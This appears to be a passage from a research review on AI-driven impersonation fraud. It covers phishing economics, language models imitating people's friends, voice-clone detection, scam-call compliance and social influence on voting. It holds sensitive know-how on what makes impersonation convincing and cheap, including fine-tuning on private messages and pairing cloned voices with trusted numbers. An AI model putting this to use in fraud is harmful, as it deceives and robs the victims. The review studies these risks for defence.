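Of the 487 students, 72% entered valid credentials, so at least 72% of those who clicked went on to log in. A friend's name and a familiar login can evidently persuade people to enter a password after they click. Neither of the newer experiments can show whether a stranger's email would do the same, because clicking led to an explanation or a survey and no one was asked for a password.

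These experiments did not measure how often a click on a phishing link earns the attacker money, because no one in them lost any. Heiding and colleagues say that the literature has no credible figure for this, so they use 2.35%, the median conversion rate for online shops and other legitimate businesses, whose industry averages range from 0.6% to 7.9%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed conversion rate. In the journal version, at the median rate, an attacker who could earn an average US wage makes about $66 an hour more with the automated tool than in an ordinary job. At the lowest rate, the attacker makes $11 an hour less. The break-even point for building the tool is about 9,900 targets, nearly the same as in the earlier version.

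The same assumptions give a rough idea of what personal detail was worth in Braunschweig. If people there had clicked on generic emails at a rate of 5.9%, the 3,177 delivered messages would have drawn about 186 clicks instead of 330. At the median conversion rate, the extra 144 clicks would mean three or four more victims. At Heiding and colleagues' figure of $136 per victim, they would bring in about $460, compared with roughly $100 in computing costs. At the lowest conversion rate, the extra income would be about $118, barely more than the computing cost.

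This arithmetic fits acquaintance impersonation poorly, though. Someone posing as a friend may not need a link, since he can ask for money in the next message. A recipient might also readily open a friend's photo link but still phone the friend before sending $500. Neither a click rate nor a shop's conversion rate would capture that difference in caution.

### A friend's name and personal detail together

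The obvious next experiment would compare generic emails with emails containing personal details collected by a model, each sent as if from either a stranger or a friend. No published field experiment appears to have done this. In the earlier work on phishing with language models that Czybik and colleagues reviewed, the studies with thousands of recipients all used the same text for everyone, and the studies that tailored emails to individuals did not send them to their targets. One of the large studies, Bethany and colleagues' test of lateral phishing at a university, comes closest to using a familiar sender.

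In a survey reported in *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job, their duties, the first name of a coworker and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails, using more of this information in some than in others. The participants, who knew the emails were fake, said they would open the link in 32% of cases when GPT-4o had been given only their workplace, and in 43% when it had been given all the information.

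Participants chose to open the link in 47% of emails in which a named sender mentioned the coworker, compared with 31% of emails from a department. But only the most detailed emails could mention the coworker, so other details may explain some of the difference. Comparing emails within that most detailed set partly avoids this problem. Participants chose to open the link in about 142 of the 300 emails in which a named sender mentioned the coworker (47%), and in about 12 of the other 58 (21%). However, GPT-4o decided which emails took which form, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

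The researchers left the choice of sender to the model, and none of the 1,436 emails in the study posed as the coworker. They suggest that the model's safety training may have discouraged direct impersonation, or that it didn't try it because nobody had asked for it, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey therefore measured the effect of mentioning someone the recipient knows, and the effect of combining the details with writing as that person remains untested.

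Francia and colleagues say they didn't run a field experiment because it would have meant sending real workplaces deceptive emails full of colleagues' names and projects. Repeating the Indiana experiment with a modern model would raise similar concerns. In Braunschweig, the staff council and the data-protection officers approved emails from invented outsiders as part of compulsory training. Staff could not withdraw, because the researchers had kept no record of who clicked. The council seems unlikely to have approved emails in the names of staff members' friends.

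How the two effects would combine is therefore a guess. A plain email in a friend's name got 72% of the Indiana students to log in, so personal detail could have added at most 28 percentage points there. It might add more when the friend asks for something people guard more carefully, such as money. It could also backfire if the detail is wrong. One of Francia and colleagues' participants distrusted an email that mentioned lesson plans because the participant's job didn't involve any. Such a mistake could look more suspicious coming from a friend, who should know what the recipient does.

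## Can a model pass as someone the judge knows?

The emails in the Indiana experiment carried a friend's name but were not written to sound like the friend, and most students still gave up their passwords. A fraudster who wants a bank transfer may have to answer questions first, and each answer gives the recipient another chance to notice that something is off.

Three research teams have tested whether a language model can keep up an imitation of someone the judge knows. All the models tested date from 2024, so the results are closer to a lower bound on what current models can do than to an estimate of it.

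### Three-minute chats

In *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues built imitations of 12 people from their private message histories. The 114 participants ranged from casual acquaintances to close family of the person they were judging. In each three-minute chat, a participant talked with either the real person or a model, then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Participants learned the answer before starting the next chat. The researchers delayed the models' replies to match the real person's typing speed.

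The researchers built the imitations in two ways. In the prompted versions, a commercial model saw 15 to 38 messages from one of the person's chats and wrote in that style. For the fine-tuned versions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the person's own messages. Most versions also had a memory, a searchable set of summaries of the person's past conversations.

The pass rate is the share of chats in which the judge thought the partner was the real person. Half of the assigned topics were general, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and half were personal, such as a favourite vacation.

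| Chat partner | Pass rate | Average rating, general topics | Average rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |
| Fine-tuned Llama with memory | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| Fine-tuned Llama without memory | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with memory | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Prompted o1 with memory | 13% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Prompted GPT-4o with memory | 5% | 2.33 | 1.82 |

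The gap between 44% and 25% is too large to put down to chance, and it favours a model far smaller than Claude. The two points that memory added are well within the margin of error. Memory seemed to help on personal topics but hurt slightly on general ones, where the model sometimes included remembered details that didn't belong.

A version fine-tuned on 500 examples passed 25% of the time, the same as Claude, and one fine-tuned on 4,000 passed 35%. Fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing per person. Someone who texts a lot could produce 500 examples in a few weeks.

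To see what 44% means for a judge, suppose that half of the chat partners are real. A judge who says "yes, that's my friend" would be right 61% of the time against the best imitation and 74% of the time against Claude. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

### Why the real person often failed

Judges mistook the real person for an AI in 29% of chats, so a perfect imitation would score about 71%. The best model reached 63% of that score.

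The researchers don't explain the figure, but the study's design may be part of the reason. Participants knew that some partners were AIs, and only 285 of the roughly 1,000 chats were with the real person. Anyone who noticed that AIs came up more often had good reason to answer "AI" when in doubt. But neither accuracy nor ratings changed significantly from round to round, so participants don't seem to have learned this from the answers.

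Suspicion alone leads judges to mistake many real people for AI. In a Turing test by Jones and Bergen, where judges only had to decide whether an unknown partner was human, humans passed 66% of the time.

Topics such as why shopping carts have one squeaky wheel also gave friends few chances to prove who they were. Real people got higher ratings on personal topics than on general ones, which fits this explanation.

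### What helped judges notice

The only facts about the judges that predicted how well they did were how often they texted with the person and how much experience they had with AI. Closeness did not predict performance, and siblings and good friends struggled if they rarely texted.

A mother who always phones her son has seldom seen how he writes, so she is poorly placed to notice a fake message from him. This could make her a good target for an impersonator, even though the Facebook models of tie strength would have overlooked her.

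The judges consistently exposed the models by asking about something current, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show or the weather where the friend was, but not by asking "Are you AI?" or using well-known tricks for confusing chatbots. The halftime question probably no longer works, because many models can now search the web. A question about where the friend is right now should still work unless the attacker knows the answer, which they might from reading the friend's posts or messages.

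Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the general public would be worse at spotting the models, which seems likely because experience with AI helped participants spot them.

### Friends and strangers judging the same replies

Knowing the person makes a difference, though, as a small test in *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows. A volunteer gave the researchers about 72,700 private messages spanning more than ten years. The volunteer and five imitations built on a small open-weight model then answered the same 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about personal opinions.

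Judges saw the six replies to each question in random order and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had read a short profile covering the volunteer's work, education and demographic details.

The strangers ranked one imitation, by an untrained model that could look up relevant old messages, above the volunteer's own replies. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any other, and clearly above the best imitation. Both groups judged the same texts, so the difference must come from what the judges knew.

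The researchers' significance tests treat the rankings as independent, but they came from only 12 people and concerned one volunteer. The finding that friends did better than strangers is believable, but we don't know how much better friends in general would do.

A much larger test with strangers had a similar result. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 360 people recruited online some of a user's past messages and two replies, one by the user and one by a model with 8 billion parameters. The participants had to pick the user's reply. They chose the model's instead 57% of the time for chat messages and 50% of the time for Reddit comments. Guessing would give 50%.

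The researchers trained this model by rewarding it when a second model could not tell its replies from the user's. They then tested it on people who were not in its training data, giving it only a few of each person's past conversations. IMPersona needed a separate round of training for each new person. A general-purpose imitator would let an attacker with thousands of targets skip that step, but no one has tested whether it would fool the friends of the person it imitates.

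The AI judge rated GPT-5 little better than the small model before training, even though GPT-5 is far stronger in general. Its replies were long and cautious and read like an assistant's. IMPersona found much the same about prompted models, so greater general ability doesn't automatically make a model a better impersonator.

### A contest with the real person's friends

A fraudster could also ask a person to do the imitating. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with human impersonators in the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats at the same time with the target, who is someone the judge knows, and an impersonator. After at most ten minutes, the judge has to say which is which.

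In the all-human version, 30 students played in groups of three who knew each other well. They discussed invented emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The judges picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), so they were not reliably better than chance at telling two friends apart by text.

The researchers then built an imitation of the paper's lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model, without any extra training. For each reply, the system searched an archive of 434,085 messages from six platforms and gave the model the most relevant passages. The model also got the results of a personality test, the author's notes on his own writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Each reply cost about four cents.

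Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years, acted as judges or impersonators. They knew that someone would be pretending, but the researchers didn't tell them that an AI was involved. In one round, the AI and a friend each posed as the author, and the judge picked the AI as the real author in 7 of 10 games. In another, the AI played against the author himself, and the judges picked the author in 13 of 20 games. When asked afterwards, six of the 20 participants said they had suspected that a player might be an AI.

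The numbers are too small to show either that the system imitates the author better than his friends do or that it does so worse than he does himself.

### Why 7 of 10 and 13 of 20 prove little

A judge who cannot tell the players apart will choose each half the time, like a fair coin. Ten flips of a fair coin split 7 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, 34% of the time, and twenty flips split 13 to 7 or more unevenly 26% of the time. Researchers conventionally want this probability below 5%, which would have required a split of at least 9 to 1 in ten games or 15 to 5 in twenty.

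The result doesn't show that the system was as convincing as the author, either. If his friends really would pick him 65% of the time, an experiment with 20 games would produce 15 or more correct choices only about one time in four. Statisticians call this probability the power of the experiment, and they usually aim for 80%.

A standard approximation gives the number of games that would reach this target:

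*games needed = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.65 − 0.5))²*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The numerator is about 1.38. Dividing it by 0.15 gives 9.2, and squaring that gives roughly 85 games. Showing that a 70% win rate against human impersonators differs from 50% would take about 47 games.

Those games also need to be independent, so the author would need about 85 friends who know how he writes. Few people have that many, and a convincing study would have to imitate several people, as IMPersona did.

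More games wouldn't fix all of the study's weaknesses. The author answered two chats at once, while each copy of the system handled only one, which may have made him less convincing. His friends had already read the system's messages in the earlier round, and half of them had just spent that round imitating him. The author also built the system, supplied its data and recruited the judges from his own friends. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge all of this and offer the ranking as a hypothesis.

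### Imitating someone from a few samples

The author gave his imitator ten years of messages, but an attacker may have only a few public texts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested something closer to that situation. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with a very consistent style, gave six newer commercial and open-weight models three reviews by each reviewer, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product.

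The judge here was a program that measures how similar two texts are in style. It accepted 32.5% of the reviews by Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the work of the real reviewer, 2.5% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% of those by Grok 4.1 Fast and none of those by the other three models.

Gemini led because it copied the samples. Its 400 reviews contained about 1,430 sentences that matched the samples word for word, even though half of the prompts forbade copying. Most of the other models repeated the reviewers' phrases less often than the reviewers did, so they left out some of the repetition that is part of a person's style.

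Copying might work well for a fraudster. A recipient who never saw the original sentence has no reason to suspect a message that reuses it, although one who received the same sentence last week might.

The models imitated consistent writers more easily than inconsistent ones. Writers with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to imitate, so a distinctive style doesn't seem to protect anyone.

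Gupta and Ishihara point out that ordinary readers would probably accept texts that the program rejects, since they may not look closely at style. More determined attackers can also fool such programs. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which impersonation attacks using open-source models succeeded in up to 78% of cases.

How well a model imitates someone also depends on the kind of text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested how well models could imitate more than 400 ordinary authors from a handful of samples each. The models partly captured people's styles in news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forums, where people write more informally. If that carries over to fraud, a manager's emails would be easier to imitate than a sister's text messages.

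### Style, shared memories and opinions

An impersonator can get a person's writing style, memories or opinions wrong. The tests suggest that style goes wrong first, but seldom because of vocabulary.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divided imitation into six abilities and scored seven models on each, using microblog posts, Telegram messages and characters from novels. The models did best at matching a person's choice of words and opinions, and worst at matching tone and recalling what the person had said before. They were also much better at recognising a person than at imitating one. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the real reply from four options for 84% of the Telegram users, but when it wrote the reply itself, a judge model chose that reply as the best fit only 53% of the time.

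In conversation, problems with tone show up quickly. The prompted models in IMPersona were too enthusiastic, which gave them away however many correct personal details they used. The imitation of the Illinois author overdid his habits. It used too many emojis, opened message after message with the same greeting, and started a conversation with one of his favourite exclamations, which he normally saves for the end. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't respond, which the friend found suspicious because the author would have argued.

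Giving a model more information about a person doesn't necessarily help it pass as them. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) studied digital twins, which are models that answer as a particular person using personal data. They compared twins given only someone's demographic details with twins also given much richer information, such as earlier survey answers. In English, the richer twins came closer to what people wrote about, but no closer to how they wrote it. Real people mentioned more specific names, dates and places than any of the twins did, and their texts varied more in length.

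Training on the person's own messages does improve style, as the ratings in IMPersona show. Guo and colleagues likewise found that trained models were better at small talk, while models that could look up old messages were better on opinions. Trained models that could also look up messages did best.

But training brings other mistakes. The fine-tuned models in IMPersona sometimes changed the subject abruptly, perhaps because people in real chats often react to things that happened outside the chat. Without a memory, the models also did noticeably worse than the real person on personal topics.

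Once a model can imitate someone's style passably, shared memories become its weak point. In one Illinois game, the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been for a bachelor party. The system saw the same exchange and didn't pick up on it. In another game, it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and the judge didn't know whether the author had ever been to New York. The system seldom invented facts, but it rarely used the real ones it could have looked up.

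Opinions are the hardest to assess, because a wrong opinion is easy to miss. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It averaged 0.15 for twins given only demographic details, but their answers were, on average, as close to the person's as those of the full twins.

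The twins' opinions were therefore mostly those of a typical person of the same age, income and politics. A friend may well accept such an opinion in a short chat, since people often hold the views one would expect. A mismatch with the person's real opinion would matter more if the attacker's story depended on a particular view, such as how the person feels about lending money to a brother.

Someone's style also depends on whom they are writing to. Wellyanto and colleagues found that an early version of their system was polite and reserved when they gave it only the author's family messages, and aggressively flirty when they gave it only his messages from the dating app Tinder. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone to their mother therefore needs messages that person sent to her, or at least to the family. The attacker won't find those in public posts but might get them from a hijacked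 account.

### What this says about fraud

In some ways, these tests understate how dangerous the models would be in a real fraud. The judges knew they might be facing an impostor, and their only job was to find one. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people normally assume others are who they claim to be, so an imitation that fools a suspicious judge should do better in everyday chat.

The models also had to keep a conversation going for three to ten minutes on a subject someone else had chosen. A fraudster picks the subject, can keep the conversation short, and can explain odd writing by claiming to be in a hurry or typing on a borrowed phone.

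Other features of these studies favour the models. Shi and colleagues used years of private messages that participants had willingly shared, and the Illinois author wrote an autobiography for the model imitating him. A stranger would have to steal such material, for example through an AI assistant with access to it. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages.

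More importantly, nobody in these tests asked for anything. A friend debating whether cereal is a soup gives the recipient no reason to check who they are, but one who suddenly needs $2,000 does. Shi and colleagues got every model they tested to go along with scenarios of this kind, but they didn't measure whether anyone would have paid. A pass rate therefore can't stand in for a compliance rate, the share of people who do what the sender asks.

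The researchers who ran the Illinois game also disqualified players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic, because asking what someone gave you for your birthday would have made the game too easy. In real life people can protect themselves by asking such questions, as the Massachusetts authorities advise.

No study has measured how large these effects are, so the 44% can't be adjusted to give a success rate for fraud. The likely direction of the adjustment depends on what the attacker has. Someone who hijacks an account gets the message archive, the right style for each contact and the ability to write from the real account, and these tests probably understate what they could do with an unsuspecting recipient. Someone who has only public posts is more like the prompted models, with less data, and would probably not last long in a conversation with a close friend.

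He may not need to, since poor imitation mainly limits an attacker whose victim writes back.

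## Experiments with cloned voices and trusted phone numbers

On a phone call, the victim can ask questions immediately, but she may not do so if the voice sounds like her daughter. How much a cloned voice helps an attacker depends on whether it sounds human, whether it sounds like the right person, and whether the listener does what the caller asks. Press reports often fail to distinguish these. A voice can sound human without sounding like the daughter, and a mother who believes the voice may still call her daughter's office before she pays.

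### Whether a clone sounds human

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with a commercial service, giving it only two of each person's 32 recorded answers to prompts. They played single clips, half real and half cloned, to 300 listeners. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices as real and 60.8% of the clones as clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer ones.

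In a study published in September 2025, Lavan and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London found that listeners judged cloned voices to be human almost as often as real ones. The rates were 58% for clones and 62% for real voices, according to Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone*, a 2026 review of the evidence by Steffen Zahn. The team used about four minutes of speech per voice, which may be why its clones did better.

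Zahn doubts the popular claim that three seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice. He traces it to a research system tested on clean studio and audiobook recordings, and to the McAfee figure, whose method the company never published. He thinks a few seconds produce a recognisable likeness, but that a clone needs roughly ten to sixty seconds of clear speech to stay convincing through a whole call.

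*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test, an online game that collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on synthetic voices from 138 systems. In each round, the player heard one clip, called it real or fake, and immediately learned the answer. Half of the clips were real. Compared with a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 systems, accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

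Practice helped a little. Players judged 67% of clips correctly in their first five rounds and 71% after fifteen, but they stopped improving at about twenty. After twenty corrections in a row, they still misjudged more than a quarter of the clips. Age and native language made no clear difference.

### How suspicion passes for skill

A listener who calls every clip fake gets every clone right and every real voice wrong. Anyone who saw only her score on clones would think her a perfect detector, although she may hear no difference at all. A simple subtraction exposes her:

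*ability to tell them apart = share of clones called fake − share of real voices called fake*

The result is zero for someone who always answers "fake", for someone who always answers "real", and on average for someone who flips a coin.

| Listening test | Clones called fake | Real voices called fake | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 45.6 |
| Online game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 35.3 |
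| Online game, 2026, only commercial and language-model voices | 65.4% | 35.9% | 29.5 |
| Clones of 220 people | 60.8% | 32.6% | 28.2 |
| London study | 42% | 38% | 4 |

The table supports only part of Müller and Choong's conclusion that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they did in 2021 and have mainly become more distrustful of real speech. If players had only grown more suspicious, they would have called more of the fakes fake too. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, assumes that listeners perceive how fake a clip sounds with some random error and call it fake if it passes a personal threshold. Under that model, players who heard flaws as well as in 2021 but were as suspicious as in 2026 would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71%, so the fakes probably also became harder to detect.

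In the researchers' breakdown, players caught 74.9% of the voices from older types of system, but only 65.4% of those from commercial services and from systems built like language models, the kinds a fraudster could most easily get. Players' accuracy on real voices may also have fallen because some of the real clips in 2026 came from collections that did not exist in 2021 and could sound odder.

Distrust of real voices also does harm, because a daughter who really has been in an accident needs her mother to believe her.

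In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of scam calls about subjects such as tax and lottery wins, and correctly identified the voice as AI or human only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The researchers conclude that listeners could not tell the two apart. But listeners labelled human clips as AI about 25 percentage points more often than they did AI clips, which suggests that they heard a difference but misinterpreted it. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so a mistake about one voice affected four clips. The human speakers also read out hesitations such as "um" that the researchers had written into the script, which may have made them sound less natural than the software. None of the AI voices imitated a particular person.

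### Whether it sounds like the right person

Barrington and colleagues gave a second group of 304 listeners a different task. The listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices might be synthetic.

When listeners heard two real clips of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. The median fell to 83% when one clip was a clone of that person, and to 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. Listeners could therefore usually tell similar voices apart, and the clones kept most of what makes a voice recognisable.

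Tang and Groh's *VIPBench* (2026) tested 1,290 listeners on real and cloned voices of 100 American public figures, with the real clips taken from interviews and podcasts. Listeners heard a clone and a real clip as the same person 59% of the time. They heard two real clips of the same person from different recordings as the same person only 69% of the time, and clips of two different people as the same person 26% of the time.

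Most of the gap between the 59% and the 83% comes from differences between the tests rather than from the newer clones. In the earlier study, each person recorded every clip through the same web application, while in *VIPBench* even the real voices changed from one interview to the next. In both studies, the clones got roughly five sixths as many "same" answers as a second real recording did.

Some clones did far better than others. In *VIPBench*, most listeners heard two different people in a quarter of the pairs with a clone of the right speaker, and the vote was tied in another 16%. Each of these pairs had only about ten votes, so chance explains some of the spread. Tang and Groh note that knowing which clones people accept could help fraudsters as well as defenders, and they chose not to publish guidance on making clones more acceptable.

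In all of these tests, listeners heard clear recordings without distractions. Real calls probably make detection harder, because a phone line removes some of the detail in a voice and a frightened parent has less attention to spare. But a fraudster's clone usually has to say something new and emotional, and the studies provide little evidence of how convincing clones sound when they cry.

### What listeners say they would do

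For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Verdun and colleagues asked a representative sample of 4,100 US adults who use the internet how they would respond to a scam call. Each person heard a recording or read a transcript of a single call. Each call used one of five stories, about a MasterCard account, a Gmail account, a donation, a grandmother and the police, or a sister in distress.

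Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply with the AI-powered calls. The figure was highest, at 36.1%, for the call from a sister in distress, which used a cloned voice.

The researchers prepared 37 versions of the experiment and assigned people to them at random, so the people in this version heard a voice that had been cloned in advance. For nearly all of them, it must have been a stranger's voice rather than their own sister's. The 36.1% therefore reflects the effect of a frightened, realistic voice and a story about family, but not the effect of recognising the voice, which distinguishes acquaintance impersonation.

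The result is also hard to attribute to the clone. When a human stranger read the donation appeal, 32.6% of listeners said they would or might comply. If the researchers divided people evenly among the 37 versions, each version had about 110 participants. The figure for the sister could then be off by nine percentage points in either direction, which would make the two results indistinguishable.

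Compliance depended on the caller's story. The odds of complying with the sister's call were 5.3 times the odds for the MasterCard call, which implies that only about 10% of people would or might have complied with the MasterCard call. The Gmail call did no better. All ratings of the callers were lower for scams than for neutral content, in the transcripts as well as the recordings. Much of the suspicion therefore came from the words.

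These are statements of intention, and it is unclear whether 36.1% is too high or too low for real calls. It could be too low because people answering a survey have time to think and do not believe a daughter is in danger, and because the Indiana and German experiments suggest that people under-report falling for scams. It could be too high because the figures count everyone who was unsure, and an unsure person may well hang up or call to check. Participants also did not have to go to a bank and hand over their own money.

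Participants correctly identified 70.3% of the AI callers, but this overstates their ability to recognise AI, because they also took between 54% and 76% of the human callers for AI, depending on the version. The difference between the two rates is somewhere between −5 and +16 points, which is close to guessing. Frequent AI users did no better than people who never used AI. In the chat experiments with friends, experience with AI did help judges, perhaps because chatbots have writing habits that frequent users learn to spot.

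Heiding and colleagues found that the best predictor of willingness to comply was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought the voice was human. That makes sense for a donation request, since a charity might really use an automated caller. But a listener who realises that her sister's voice is synthetic knows at once that the call is a fraud, so detection should matter more when the caller impersonates someone the listener knows than in the other scams.

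### What an hour of calls earns

The same researchers estimated what a scam caller would earn. A human caller would lose $27 an hour at US wages. Of the six voice models, three would also lose money, and the other three would make between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system would take about 260 hours of an engineer's time and cost $16,120, the same sum as in the email study. The three profitable models would have to make calls nonstop for between 226 and 655 days to recover that cost.

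The researchers call this roughly break-even but expect better models to widen the margin. They think the danger at present comes from cheap automation and that AI callers have shown no special ability to persuade, but they do not rule out such an ability in future systems.

The payback times are for a system that makes one call at a time. At a profit of $3 an hour per line, a system running 100 lines would recover its cost in a little over two days if enough people answered. Low hourly profits are therefore much less reassuring for software than for a human caller.

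The comparison with human callers depends on wages. A gang that pays its callers the Russian wage from Heiding's email study would lose far less than $27 an hour, if it lost anything, so automation would save it less money.

Posing as a relative takes more work than faking a call from a bank. The attacker must find a recording of each relative, link it to the right person's phone number, and repeat this for every new target. The call may also need a human. Zahn distinguishes text-to-speech, in which software speaks typed words, from voice conversion, in which a person speaks and software changes only the timbre. He argues that only conversion can cope with a victim who cries and asks questions. If so, each call would again occupy a person, and the cost barrier Herley described would partly return. But voice models can now hold a spoken conversation without a human operator, so that barrier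 may not last long.

All of this depends on a guess about how many people pay. A survey that uses recordings can't measure that number, which matters as much here as the conversion rate did for emails.

### Calls from real relatives and friends

Only one published experiment appears to have played a cloned voice to people who knew its owner. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted.

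The researchers report that the familiar voice and number together were highly persuasive and got recipients to do what the caller asked. Participants on both sides of the calls expected the trick to work especially well when the caller claimed a family emergency, such as a grandchild's arrest or a relative's car crash. The only immediate defence they could see was a code word that would be hard for outsiders to guess.

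This is the closest any experiment has come to the real attack, but it had only seven recipients. Even if all of them had complied, the true rate among similar people could be as low as 59%. The researchers sorted what people told them into themes and did not set out to measure a rate. Their method is better for learning how such a call feels than how often it works. The calls also combined the cloned voice with the trusted number, so the experiment can't show which had more effect.

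Older work suggests that the caller's number matters a good deal by itself. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) describes ten telephone phishing experiments run over a working week on 3,000 people at a university, who had no warning. A false caller number significantly raised the chance that they would reveal their US Social Security number, which can help a thief open accounts in their name. According to Bhatti and colleagues, people in these experiments often went along with the calls despite voicing suspicion.

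That last finding is awkward for anyone who hopes that better hearing will stop voice fraud. Some people comply while they doubt.

The 2019 experiments did not imitate the recipients' friends, and a friend's number could have a stronger effect. When a number matches one in the recipient's contacts, the phone displays the stored name, so a mother sees "Anna" on the screen before anyone speaks. She then expects Anna's voice, and an imperfect clone may be enough to convince her.

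Del Mastro's caller had a cloned voice but not a familiar number. To find out what each adds, researchers would need to compare four kinds of call, combining a cloned voice or a stranger's voice with a familiar or unknown number. They would also need a few hundred pairs of relatives rather than seven.

### Whether knowing the voice helps

A mother would presumably notice a bad copy of her daughter's voice sooner than a stranger would. The text experiments give this some support, because friends did better than strangers and people who often texted with the person did best. By the same logic, a mother who always phones her son should be a good judge of his voice.

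Tang and Groh cite earlier studies of real voices in which listeners tended to hear two recordings of one stranger as two people, but did so less often when they knew the speaker. Listeners who don't know the speaker compare the sounds of the two clips, while those who do match what they hear against long-term memory of how the person sounds when hoarse, tired, laughing or half asleep.

A mother who has learned to recognise her daughter's voice through a cold and a bad line may mistake a flawed clone for her daughter, and put the flaws down to crying. This is an inference from how people hear real voices, and nobody has tested it properly with clones. It fits what the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun told Arshad about familiar timbre lowering people's defences.

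Existing data don't settle how well people can detect clones of voices they know. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), Barnekow, Binder and colleagues cloned a professor's voice and surveyed 102 people, some of whom knew the voice. On average, only 37% could tell the real voice from the fake. That average combines people who knew the professor with people who didn't, and the software is now five years old.

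*VIPBench* used much newer clones and also asked listeners to name the speaker. They couldn't in 78% of the judgments, so the 59% for clones mostly describes strangers. People who recognised the speaker may have listened differently. The best program for measuring how alike two voices sound predicted their answers less well (a correlation of 0.56) than it predicted other listeners' answers (0.63). This would be expected if they were relying on memory, but there were also fewer of their answers for each pair of clips, and the extra noise could produce the same drop.

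Knowing a celebrity's voice from podcasts is also a poor proxy for knowing a sister's voice. Tang and Groh included only public figures and say they cannot compare them with private individuals.

Familiarity probably also matters in a way that has little to do with hearing. A mother knows where her daughter should be, what her daughter would call her, and whom her daughter would ring first. She can use that knowledge only if she keeps the caller talking about something other than the emergency, which the caller has invented to prevent that. An experiment that reproduced the panic would be hard to justify to any ethics committee, so the next tests with real families will probably involve smaller requests, such as a forgotten password or a loan of $50.

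## Experiments on political influence through friends

Someone who lends a friend $50 when asked may also vote because a friend asks. The email and telephone experiments measured clicks, passwords and willingness to comply, and none of them concerned politics. Political scientists have run much larger experiments on voting, but with real friends. Their results show how much friends can influence voting, but not how much of that influence an impersonator would have.

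### Friends' faces on election day

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million adult Facebook users in the United States saw a reminder to vote at the top of their news feeds. It had a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, and up to six profile pictures of friends who had clicked the button. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, compared these users with two randomly chosen groups of about 600,000 each. One group saw the reminder without the pictures, and the other saw no reminder.

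The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing, while the reminder without faces made no measurable difference. Given the margin of error, the true effect of the faces could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7 points. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and found an effect of 0.24 points (*Social influence and political mobilization*).

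The reminder also affected people through their friends. A person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who had seen the version with faces, an effect just outside the range that chance would usually produce. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. Bond and colleagues counted friends as close if they interacted unusually often on the site, which was true of about 10 of the average user's 149 friends. They estimate that the reminder produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

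An impersonator could not count on the full close-friend effect, because it includes whatever the friend did after seeing the reminder. Bond and colleagues think some of the influence may have passed between friends in person, and an impersonator who can only send messages in a friend's name could not reproduce that part.

### Texts from friends

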